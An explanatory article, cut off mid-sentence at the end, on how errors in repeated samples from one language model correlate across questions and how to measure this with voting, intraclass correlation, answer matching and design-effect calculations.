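# Measuring how correlated errors are across samples from one language model

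## What it means for errors to be correlated across samples

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will usually word its answer differently each time it is asked the same question. Sometimes the answers also differ in substance: out of twenty, sixteen may give one date for a battle and four another. Some wrong answers appear only once in twenty attempts, while others appear nearly every time. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer helps only against the rarer mistakes. Researchers often describe the recurring ones as "correlated across samples", where a sample is one complete answer to a given prompt. The phrase conflates how likely a model is to give a particular wrong answer to one question with how much that likelihood varies from question to question.

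### How a model draws an answer

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In its plain form, this procedure is called ancestral sampling, and it is mathematically the same as drawing the whole answer at once from the model's distribution over complete texts, as the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) explains. So with the settings held constant, each prompt has one distribution over answers, and each sample is a draw from it.

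The best-known setting is the temperature, *T*. The software divides every score by *T* before computing the probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At *T* = 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%; at *T* = 2, about 47%, 33% and 19%. A low temperature therefore favours the most likely token, and a high one makes the probabilities more even. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, every token keeps some probability at any temperature above zero, so a rare error stays possible. Removing unlikely tokens requires a different setting, such as top-*k* sampling, which discards all but the *k* most likely tokens.

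At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. In theory this gives the same text every time, but in practice it often does not. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 of the responses went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". This happened because servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a group changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. That can change the sums slightly, which is enough to flip the choice between two tokens with almost equal scores.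 When the researchers made the arithmetic independent of group size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The effect is worse in models that reason at length before answering. In these models, rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Users of some recent models cannot change the temperature. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a technical page for a model that Anthropic launched in June 2026, states that the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset. A user's post in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message with the same restriction. Researchers can therefore measure the spread of repeated samples from such models only at the maker's setting.

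### Voting over samples

If a model's answers to a question vary, one can collect several and return the most common. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency. It used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The usual practice was to take a single greedy answer, but Wang, Wei and colleagues drew 40 samples per question, ignored the reasoning and returned the most frequent final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. That model is long out of date, but the procedure is still in common use.

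A vote can beat greedy decoding even though greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. For example, a model might open its reasoning on a problem in one of three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Greedy decoding returns 17 because the most likely opening leads to that answer. The other two openings lead to the correct answer, 18, so each sample has a 60% chance of giving 18, and a vote over enough samples returns it. The answer a model gives most often to a prompt is its modal answer, and one greedy run does not reliably return it.

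The most common answer is not guaranteed to be right. Wang and colleagues relied on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when diverse, agree on their final answer more than incorrect ones do. This is plausible for arithmetic, because a calculation can go wrong in many ways and most of them lead to different numbers, which splits the wrong votes. It is less plausible when there are few possible wrong answers. One of their tasks asked whether a coin still showed heads after a series of flips, so each question had only one possible wrong answer. On that task, PaLM-540B was already more likely to be right than wrong on most questions, and voting raised its score from 88.2% with greedy decoding to 91.2%. The much smaller UL2-20B scored 50.4% with greedy decoding and 50.5% with voting.

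### Independent on one prompt, correlated over many

The claim that one model's samples have correlated errors usually starts from a correct observation. In *Model Capability Dominates*, which describes an entry in a mathematics competition for AI, Nitarach (2026) notes that a model given one prompt keeps making certain errors "regardless of random seed" (the number that starts the random choices). Nitarach concludes that eight attempts can be worth far fewer than eight votes.

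On a single prompt, though, repetition is not correlation. A coin weighted to land heads 95% of the time will land heads over and over, and its tosses are still independent: anyone who knows the weighting learns nothing about the next toss from the last one. Separate samples for one prompt behave in the same way. Each starts from the same text and the same probabilities, uses fresh random numbers and has no access to the others. A model that gives a certain wrong answer with probability 0.95 repeats it because 0.95 is a high probability. (The condition is that the requests really are separate. If a user asks for ten answers within one conversation, the later ones can depend on the earlier.)

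Errors are correlated across samples when the prompt is also chosen at random. If one sample for a question drawn from a large test is wrong, the question is probably hard for the model, or one on which it tends to make a particular mistake, so a second sample for the same question is more likely to be wrong too. The usual measure of this correlation over the whole test is the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the spread of success rates across prompts.

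Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, separated dependence between attempts at the same problem from differences in difficulty between problems. They used a public log in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, attempted 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each in each of five sessions. If the attempts within a session had depended on one another, a problem's success rate would have varied between sessions by more than chance allows, but they found almost no such excess variation. The correlation within a problem was about 0.0007, against 0.40 for attempts pooled over all 500 problems. Differences in difficulty between problems accounted for practically all of the pooled correlation.

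Computing a correlation from one prompt at a time gives a meaningless number, as Nitarach's own results show. For 19 single problems, each with some right and some wrong attempts, Nitarach computed a correlation between attempts and found it negative every time, which the paper attributes to wrong answers scattering over many values. But the formula can only give a negative value for such problems. It compares the share of pairs in which both attempts are right with the square of the success rate. With two right out of three, both attempts are right in one of the three pairs (0.33), which is below the square of two thirds (0.44), and after scaling the result is −0.5. One right out of three also gives −0.5. For *N* attempts the formula always gives −1/(*N* − 1), so −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers. All 19 published values have this form,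 so they reflect only the number of attempts at each problem.

### Two behaviours with the same average rate

An invented example shows why the spread over prompts matters. Suppose a model shows some unwanted behaviour in 1% of its answers, and its operator tries to suppress it with a majority vote over nine samples, so that the behaviour gets through only if at least five of them show it.

In case A, the model has a 1% chance of showing the behaviour on every prompt. At least five of nine samples then show it about 1.2 times in 100 million, so the majority vote almost eliminates it. In case B, the model always shows the behaviour on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. All nine samples agree on every prompt, so the vote leaves the rate at 1%. Drawing one sample per prompt can't distinguish the two models, but drawing two can. When the first sample shows the behaviour, the second also shows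 it one time in a hundred in case A and every time in case B.

Between the two lies a whole range of models with the same average:

| How the 1% is spread | Chance that a second sample for the same prompt repeats it | Correlation | Rate after a vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance on every prompt (case A) | 1% | 0 | 0.0000012% |
| 10% chance on a tenth of prompts | 10% | 0.09 | 0.009% |
| 80% chance on 1.25% of prompts | 80% | 0.80 | 1.23% |
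| Certain on 1% of prompts (case B) | 100% | 1 | 1% |

In the 80% row, the vote does worse than a single sample. On the affected prompts, a single sample avoids the behaviour one time in five, and the vote avoids it less than half as often.

### What Condorcet's theorem requires

The idea that many fallible votes can combine into a reliable one goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that decides by majority between a correct and an incorrect option. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters err independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

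Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that whether competence or independence fails in a situation like case B depends on whether one holds the problem fixed. On any one of the affected prompts in case B, the nine samples are independent, but each is certain to be wrong, so competence fails. On a random prompt, each sample is right 99% of the time, so competence holds, but one wrong sample guarantees that the other eight are wrong too, so independence fails. Dietrich describes a tempting but faulty argument for the theorem that takes competence from the random problem and independence from the fixed one. In Dietrich's courtroom example, an innocent defendant confesses to protect the real murderer. The judges may reason separately, but they all hear the same confession, so adding judges will not help.

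Competence on a fixed problem is also hard to check from the votes alone. When nearly all the voters agree, an observer can infer that each had a high chance of voting as they did, so their competence is close to either 1 or 0. The observer can't tell which without already knowing the correct answer.

### Stochastic slips and systematic errors

Whether a vote can remove an error is therefore best judged one prompt at a time. A *stochastic slip* is an error that appears in a minority of a model's samples for a prompt and is not its most common answer. A *systematic error* is an error that is the model's most common answer, so it recurs when someone samples the prompt again. Both terms apply to a given model, prompt and settings. The same false date can be a slip for one model or prompt and a systematic error for another.

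An error can be systematic without appearing in most of the samples. For example, a wrong answer is systematic if it appears in 30% of the samples, the right answer appears in 25%, and the rest are scattered over dozens of values. A correct answer can also be the most common one without being in the majority. In the Llama log, Bay and Yearick found that the correct answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems but made up more than half of the samples on only 20%. So on a quarter of the problems, the model was wrong more often than right, but a large enough vote would still have been correct because the errors were spread over many different answers.

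Many errors are close to the boundary between slips and errors that voting can't remove. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 55% of the time. The wrong answer is a slip by definition, and a very large majority vote would remove it, but a vote of nine samples still returns it about 38% of the time.

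## Collecting the samples and deciding when two answers are the same

To tell a random slip from a systematic error, a researcher needs several samples for each question and a rule for deciding which samples give the same answer. A careless sampling plan can make a consistent answer look random, and a matching rule that is too loose can make different mistakes look the same.

### Which randomness to vary

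The simplest way to collect samples is to repeat one prompt, so that only the random choice of words differs. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew at least 64 samples this way for each of 198 graduate-level science questions, and used a checksum to confirm that the prompt template was identical in every run. Such samples show how a model's answers vary for that exact prompt, but not whether an error depends on the phrasing.

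A researcher can also vary the wording of the question, or the worked examples that precede it in the prompt. They should then draw several samples for each version and keep the versions separate. Suppose a model always answers 1912 to one wording and 1915 to another. If the researcher picks a wording at random for each sample, the two dates will appear about equally often and the model will seem to be guessing, even though its answer to each wording never varies.

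Mixing temperatures causes the same problem. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decision to refuse, partly comply or comply changed between seeds on 5.1% of prompts at temperature zero and on 23.6% at temperature 1. Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, it changed on 27.3%. This last figure doesn't describe any single temperature, and it also comes from four times as many answers per prompt, which gives more chances to see a change.

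Rewording a prompt exposes errors that resampling misses. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) compared greedy answers from eight open models on 6,000 questions with one further answer each. Disagreement marked the greedy answer as suspect, and the model's stated confidence broke ties. The test was scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer (0.5 is chance). The AUROC was 0.754 when the second answer came from the same prompt at temperature 0.8, 0.787 when it came from a reworded prompt, and 0.819 when it came from a model of another family. Agreement between samples for one prompt is therefore fairly weak evidence that an answer is right. A fixed prompt is still the correct design for measuring how often a model repeats an error on that prompt.

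Whatever varies between samples, each one needs its own fresh request, because ten copies of one stored reply would look like perfect agreement. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that repeated runs would not be independent if the provider cached replies.

### Temperature

Published measurements use different temperatures. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled at 0.5 in *Too Consistent to Detect*, Althoubi (2026) at 0.6 in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, and Bahuguna at 0.7. An error that appears in every sample in one study might appear in only most of them in another. Agreement rates (the share of samples that give the most common answer) are comparable only at the same settings. To predict how a model will behave in use, it makes sense to sample at the temperature its users will get.

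If a model's temperature is fixed, an attempt to change it may fail without warning. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports, and ignores any value a user sends. A researcher who compares four temperatures through such a service gets the same setting four times and may conclude that temperature has no effect. Other settings can fail in the same way. Althoubi recounts that Bahuguna tried to switch a hosted model's reasoning mode on and off, and that the provider accepted the instruction and ignored it. Researchers can catch this by checking on a few prompts, before a large run, that the extreme settings give different spreads of answers.

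### How many samples, and on how many questions

The right balance depends on whether the aim is to estimate average accuracy or to diagnose individual questions. For average accuracy, more questions nearly always help more than more samples. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, and gave the variance of a model's average score as

(*B* + *W*/*R*) / *N*

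where *N* is the number of problems and *R* the number of samples for each. *B* is the variance of the success rates between problems. *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of success on a given problem. Extra samples shrink only the *W*/*R* part, while extra problems shrink the whole expression.

For the median model, *W* was about a third of *B*, so sampling more answers per problem could have narrowed the confidence interval by at most 14%. At that ratio, ten answers to each of 100 problems give a standard error about 2.8 times as large as one answer to each of 1,000 problems. Repeating problems makes more sense when someone has to write and check each new one. Zhou and colleagues estimated that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as a generated answer. They sampled at temperature 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably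 raise *W* and make repetition more useful.

One answer per question can't reveal correlation, as cases A and B showed, but two or three per question are enough for a first estimate over a whole test. In the programming data, a pilot of two or three runs on half the problems predicted the intraclass correlation on the other half with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11, not much worse than the 0.08 with all five runs.

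Diagnosing single questions takes more samples. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used at least 16,384 per problem, following the rule of thumb that a success rate below 1/*n* tends to look like zero in *n* samples. Similarly, if a behaviour has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, 100 samples will miss it 37% of the time, and it takes 299 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

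A researcher with a limited budget might take more samples on questions where answers vary. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes sampling every question a few times, then dividing the remaining samples in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's first results. This is efficient for estimating average performance but poorly suited to finding systematic errors. If a question's first three answers are identical and wrong, their standard deviation is zero and the question receives no further samples, even though three samples are weak evidence of how consistently the model gives that answer.

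### Cut-off and unreadable answers

Some samples contain no usable answer, often because the model reached its token limit while still reasoning. The first remedy is to raise the limit. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) raised theirs from 128 to 256 tokens to make room for written reasoning, and Althoubi allowed 32,768 for models that reason at length.

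Researchers treat the remaining cases in different ways. Zhou and colleagues scored a response without any code as a failure, which makes sense when the question is whether a user would get a working program. Bahuguna dropped unreadable answers before taking a vote. Chejarla asked the model to restate its answer in the required format, after which only 0.18% of the greedy answers remained unreadable. (A restatement is a new output, so it might not match the original reasoning.)

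Whether cut-off answers are counted as failures or dropped can matter a great deal. If four of ten samples are right, three are wrong and three hit the length limit, accuracy is 40% with the cut-off answers counted as failures and 57% without them. Dropping them can also bias the results, because hard questions tend to need longer answers and so lose more samples. In Bahuguna's data, 99.5% of one model's answers and 98.6% of the other's were readable, so how the rest were counted could not have changed the averages much.

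An unreadable answer needs its own label when agreement is measured. If a program stores every unreadable answer as an empty string, those answers will count as matching, and "no answer" may be reported as the model's most common answer. If the program instead stores whatever fragment it found, each fragment can count as a new wrong answer. On a test with four options, one of Althoubi's models seemed to give 20 distinct answers, but exactly four remained after Althoubi excluded the responses that matched none of the options.

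### Matching by exact comparison

The usual method for numbers and option letters is to convert the answers to a standard form and check for an exact match. Chejarla's rules remove units and thousands separators from numbers, so "1,200 km" matches "1200". They also convert short text to lowercase and remove punctuation and articles, so "The Beatles" matches "beatles".

With free text, this method usually understates agreement. "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" remain different strings, so a model that always names the same wrong president can appear to give different wrong answers. Standardising can also create false agreement. If it removes units, "5 km" matches "5 miles". Under Chejarla's rule for dates, which lets a missing month or day match anything, "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, although those two dates don't match each other. A program that sorts answers into groups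 one at a time can then produce different groups depending on the order of the samples.

Asking the model for only a final number makes exact comparison easier, but it can change the errors the model makes. Pishehvar and colleagues found that this kind of prompt forced models to do long sums without writing out the steps and removed most of the larger model's advantage over the smaller one. They then let the models reason and extracted the last number from each response.

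### Matching by mutual entailment

For longer answers, researchers often use a natural language inference (NLI) model, a smaller model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers count as equivalent if each follows from the other. This method recognizes many paraphrases that exact comparison misses.

It typically fails by splitting answers that agree on the point but differ in detail. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Australia, several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented facts about its region and history. The long answers implied the short one but not the reverse, so the samples ended up in separate groups. Their semantic entropy (a measure of how widely samples spread over distinct meanings) therefore reached its maximum, even though nearly all of them named the same city. Comparing only the extracted answers solved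 the problem. Adding the question to each answer made the results worse, because the NLI model had not been trained on text in that format.

A difference in length alone can make NLI models score two equivalent answers as different. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, built 1,000 pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. NLI models gave these pairs an average score of 0.29, on a scale where 1 means equivalent.

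These splits are most damaging when a definition requires every answer to match. Tan and colleagues counted an error as self-consistent only if 15 samples and the greedy answer all had the same meaning. Those 16 answers form 120 pairs. If the test recognised each true match 99% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would recognise all 120 only 30% of the time. Counts of fully repeated errors could therefore be too low.

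### Matching by embedding distance

An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A program can then treat two answers as the same if the similarity between their lists exceeds a threshold. This is fast because the model processes each answer only once, instead of processing every pair of answers.

Using a similarity threshold to decide whether two answers are the same tends to overstate agreement, because answers to one question share nearly all their subject matter. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact, for example by saying that Alfred Wallace, not Charles Darwin, wrote *The Origin of Species*. The average similarity between the true and false versions was 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. A threshold of 0.9 would merge many such pairs and could make conflicting answers look unanimous.

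Hoche and colleagues then trained an embedding model to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which lowered the similarity to 0.45. The threshold still mattered, since raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 improved the AUROC of a disagreement score from 0.656 to 0.751. The best threshold might have been even higher.

This evidence does not show that one automatic method is better everywhere. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), entailment judged by a language model, entailment judged by an NLI model and grouping by embeddings all matched human groupings on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs. Two methods with similar agreement rates can still have opposite biases, with one merging too many answers and the other separating too many, so reading some of the merged pairs and some of the separated ones is worthwhile.

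### Using a model as judge

A large language model can compare answers too, and it can allow for paraphrase and extra detail if its instructions specify what counts as the same answer. Such judges most often compare each answer with a reference answer. Hoche and colleagues used their judge only for that comparison, not to assess the facts independently.

Right-or-wrong labels are not enough to measure repeated errors, because they make ten different mistakes look the same as one mistake made ten times. The judge must also compare the wrong answers with one another. A lenient judge will overstate agreement, for example by accepting "in the 1910s" as equivalent to "1912", and a strict one will understate it. If the judge's verdicts vary, this looks like a change in the model under test, as Larsen found in refusal tests.

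Repeating the judgement can average out random variation in a judge's ratings, but it won't correct a consistent misreading of an answer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

### Five questions with ten samples each

The following invented results are small enough to check by hand. A model answered five questions ten times each, and the prompt for each question stayed the same. Every sample was readable, and the researcher correctly identified which answers were the same.

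| Question | Right | Wrong | How the wrong samples divide | Agreement rate | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 10 | 0 | – | 100% | Right |
| Q2 | 9 | 1 | One answer, once | 90% | Right |
| Q3 | 4 | 6 | Four answers: 2, 2, 1, 1 | 40% | Right |
| Q4 | 3 | 7 | One answer, 7 times | 70% | Wrong |
| Q5 | 0 | 10 | One answer, 10 times | 100% | Wrong |

Of the 50 samples, 26 are right, so single-sample accuracy is 0.52. The errors on Q2 and Q3 are slips, while those on Q4 and Q5 are systematic. Accuracy alone barely distinguishes Q3 (40%) from Q4 (30%), and the agreement rate can't distinguish Q1 from Q5.

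The matching rule could easily change these results. If it merged the four different wrong answers to Q3, they would form a group of six samples and outnumber the right answer, making slips look like a systematic error. If it split the ten wrong answers to Q5 by wording, the model's most stable mistake would look like uncertainty.

### What a given number of samples can establish

Ten identical answers don't prove that the model always gives that answer. If the chance of a different answer is *q*, all *n* samples will avoid one with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives a 95% upper bound on the chance of a different answer:

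*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Identical samples | Upper bound on the chance of a different answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Althoubi drew eight samples per question. If all eight give the same wrong answer, the model could still have a 31% chance of giving a different answer on the next sample. With the 15 random samples that Tan and colleagues used, that chance could still be 18%.

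Getting the same answer in all ten samples is much stronger evidence that it is the most common one. An answer with a probability of 50% or less has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of filling all ten. Ten samples are therefore enough to call the error on Q5 systematic with some confidence, though a test with thousands of questions would probably contain a few such coincidences.

Split results are less secure. Two equally likely answers would split seven to three, or more unevenly, in 34% of sets of ten samples, so the result for Q4 only suggests that the wrong answer is more likely. The evidence for Q3 is even weaker. The right answer leads its nearest rivals by four to two, and six samples split between two equally likely answers would produce a lead at least that large 69% of the time. This uncertainty affected measured accuracy when Pishehvar and colleagues ran the same model twice on the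 same 250 maths problems, with ten samples per problem each time. The most common answer was right on 37.2% of problems in one run and 39.2% in the other.

### Why confidence intervals should resample questions

The table contains 50 samples but only five questions. Treating the samples as 50 independent results gives the accuracy of 0.52 a standard error of 0.07. That is too small for predicting how the model would do on new questions, because after the first sample for Q5, the other nine give almost no information about a sixth question. Calculating the standard error from the five success rates (1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0) gives 0.19, which is still a rough estimate with so few questions.

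*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses temperature zero to illustrate the problem. If ten runs return the same answers, the repeats add no information, but a test that counts them as independent overstates the amount of data tenfold.

The usual solution is a bootstrap over questions. The researcher draws five questions at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten samples for each. One draw might be Q1, Q1, Q2, Q4 and Q5, with an accuracy of 0.64; another might be Q2, Q3, Q4, Q5 and Q5, with 0.32. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. The same procedure works for agreement rates and most other measures. To compare two models, the researcher uses the same draws for both, as Chejarla did, so that an unusually easy set of questions helps both equally.

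If the only aim is to predict a rerun on exactly the same questions, the questions should stay fixed and the samples within each should vary, which gives a standard error of about 0.05 for the invented data. Pooling the samples gives 0.07, which is wrong both for this purpose and for generalizing to new questions. In Zhou and colleagues' programming tests, pooled intervals were likewise typically about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and twice as wide as they should have been for the fixed set.

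Questions can come in related groups, for instance when several refer to one passage. The unit to resample is then the whole group. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for such groups could more than triple the standard error on real tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly warns that when researchers generate harmful prompts from a few templates, the number of prompts overstates the amount of evidence.

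Adding more problems from the same template does little to reduce the standard error. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) gives an example using GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems built from templates, and a correlation of 0.74 between problems from the same template. With 20 templates, going from five problems per template to ten would reduce the standard error by only about 2%.

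## Estimating the correlation and the effective number of samples

For the invented table, pooling all 50 samples gave a standard error of 0.07, while the correct figure for new questions was 0.19. The difference comes from the intraclass correlation. A researcher can estimate this correlation from the same table and use it to calculate how much repeated samples improve an estimate of average accuracy.

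### From success rates to a correlation

Let θ be the model's success rate on a question, meaning the chance that one sample is right. This rate varies across questions, and its mean over the test is *s*, the model's average accuracy.

Suppose a researcher picks a question at random and draws two samples for it. For a given θ the samples are independent, so both are right with probability θ². Over the whole test, the chance that both are right is therefore the mean of θ². If the two samples came from different questions, each picked at random, that chance would be *s*². The mean of a square minus the square of the mean is the variance, so the covariance between two samples for the same question is Var(θ). A single sample, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has variance *s*(1 − *s*). The intraclass correlation is the ratio of the two:

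ρ = Var(θ) / [*s*(1 − *s*)]

The correlation ρ is 0 if the model has the same success rate on every question, and 1 if it always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong. In the notation of the previous section, Var(θ) is *B* and *s*(1 − *s*) is *B* + *W*, so ρ is *B*/(*B* + *W*). For the median model in the programming tests, *W* was about a third of *B*, so ρ was about 0.75.

This correlation depends only on which samples are right, not on what the wrong ones contain. If the seven wrong samples for Q4 had contained seven different answers, ρ would be the same, but a vote would have returned the right answer.

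### The analysis-of-variance estimate

Observed success rates vary more than the true ones, because ten samples give only a rough estimate of each θ. An analysis of variance corrects for this by comparing two quantities.

The between-question mean square measures how much the observed rates vary around their average. In the invented table, the rates are 1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, and their squared distances from the average of 0.52 add up to 0.708. Multiplying that sum by the ten samples per question and dividing by four (the number of questions minus one) gives 1.77.

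The within-question mean square measures how much samples for the same question vary. Each question contributes 10 × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its observed success rate. The contributions are 0, 0.9, 2.4, 2.1 and 0, which total 5.4. Dividing by 45 (the 50 samples minus the five questions) gives 0.12. The estimate for *n* samples per question is then:

ρ = (between − within) / (between + (*n* − 1) × within) = (1.77 − 0.12) / (1.77 + 9 × 0.12) ≈ 0.58

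Counting pairs gives the same result. Two different samples for the same question are both right 40% of the time, and two samples for different questions are both right 23.5% of the time. The difference, 0.165, is the estimated covariance. The estimated variance of one sample is 0.52 − 0.235 = 0.285, so the estimated correlation is 0.165 / 0.285 = 0.58.

In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a shortcut and replace the 23.5% with 27%, the square of the average accuracy. This lowers the estimate for the invented table to 0.52. The discrepancy shrinks as the number of questions grows and hardly matters with hundreds of them.

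Five questions are far too few for a reliable estimate. Leaving out Q5 lowers ρ to 0.42, and leaving out Q3 raises it to 0.73. Yu and colleagues tested how many questions a pilot needs, with four samples per question. The standard deviation of the estimate was at most 14% of its value with 50 questions and about 21% with 25. A bootstrap over questions gives a confidence interval for ρ, as it does for accuracy.

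The estimate can be slightly negative when success rates barely differ, and Bay and Yearick recommend reporting zero in that case. If all samples in the test are right, or all are wrong, both mean squares are zero and the data contain no information about ρ.

### What the effective number measures

The average of *n* samples for one randomly chosen question has a variance made up of *n* separate variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances. Adding them up and dividing by *n*² gives:

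*s*(1 − *s*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term from survey research. Pollsters use it because people in the same household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing five people in one home is less informative than interviewing five strangers. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective number of samples:

*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

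In the invented table the design effect is 6.2, so ten samples for a question are worth about 1.6 independent ones. Two samples would be worth 1.3 and a hundred would be worth 1.7. The effective number of samples per question cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.73 here. All 50 samples together are worth about eight answers to eight different questions, which would have a standard error of 0.19, the same figure calculated earlier from the five success rates.

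These numbers apply only to estimates of average accuracy over questions like those in the test. For an estimate of how often the model gets Q4 right, the effective number of samples is the full ten, because samples for a fixed question are independent.

Even people who study this correlation can easily forget the design effect. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) first gives a standard error that divides by the total number of runs, as if every run were independent. It later gives the correct variance, which separates differences between questions from differences between runs. On the invented table, the first formula would make the standard error about 2.7 times too small.

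### The beta-binomial version

The analysis of variance makes no assumption about how success rates are distributed. The beta-binomial model does. It assumes that θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and that the number of right samples for each question is then binomial. The mean success rate is α/(α + β), and the variance works out as *s*(1 − *s*)/(α + β + 1), so:

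ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

The formulas can also be solved for α and β. A mean of 0.52 and a correlation of 0.58 give α ≈ 0.38 and β ≈ 0.35. Both parameters are below 1, so the curve is U-shaped, with most questions near 0 or 1.

Assuming a shape for the distribution of accuracy across questions makes it possible to predict more than the average. Yu and colleagues predicted how often more than half of 32 samples would be right on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. This is a stricter test than a vote, which the right answer can win with fewer than half of the samples. A statistical model that treated every question as equally hard predicted 100% for Qwen2.5-7B (the actual figure was 81.9%) and 20.6% for Mistral-7B (actual 42.4%). The beta-binomial predictions for three models were within 1.5 percentage points of the actual figures.

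Those predictions used the same data for fitting and testing. Yu and colleagues also fitted the curve to four samples per question on half the questions and used it to predict the results of 32 samples on the other half. The errors rose to between 3.3 and 4.8 points, compared with 18 to 24 points for the equal-difficulty model.

### Published values

Bay and Yearick estimated ρ for two models that Meta released in 2024, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used public logs with up to 10,000 samples per question on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The estimates ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, so 10,000 samples of one question measured average accuracy only about as precisely as two independent answers would.

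These models are more than two years old, and both tests are in mathematics, so the range is a poor default for current models or other tasks. Newer measurements cover few models. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B in thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks that often require tools.

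| Model and test | Average accuracy | ρ | Limit 1/ρ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 77% | 0.47 | 2.1 | Bay and Yearick |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 93% | 0.41 | 2.5 | Bay and Yearick |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 27% | 0.48 | 2.1 | Bay and Yearick |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 48% | 0.61 | 1.6 | Bay and Yearick |
| Qwen3.5-9B thinking, GSM8K | 93% | 0.38 | 2.7 | Yu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o with search, hardest GAIA level | 7% | 0.30 | 3.3 | Mustahsan and colleagues |
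| GPT-5 with search, hardest GAIA level | 44% | 0.63 | 1.6 | Mustahsan and colleagues |

Some of these estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Llama-3-70B on GSM8K runs from 0.24 to 0.54, probably because few of the questions were difficult for the model. The estimate for Qwen3.5-9B could be too high because about 5% of its samples hit the length limit and counted as wrong, and cut-offs tend to cluster on particular questions.

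Mustahsan and colleagues interpret a high correlation as good reliability, and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation rises too. A high correlation means that runs tend to repeat their outcomes, but the repeated outcome can be a failure. For example, the correlation can rise when a model goes from getting a question right half the time to always getting it wrong.

All of these values combine differences between questions with any dependence between samples for the same question. If ρ_b is the between-question correlation and ρ_w the within-question correlation, the total is:

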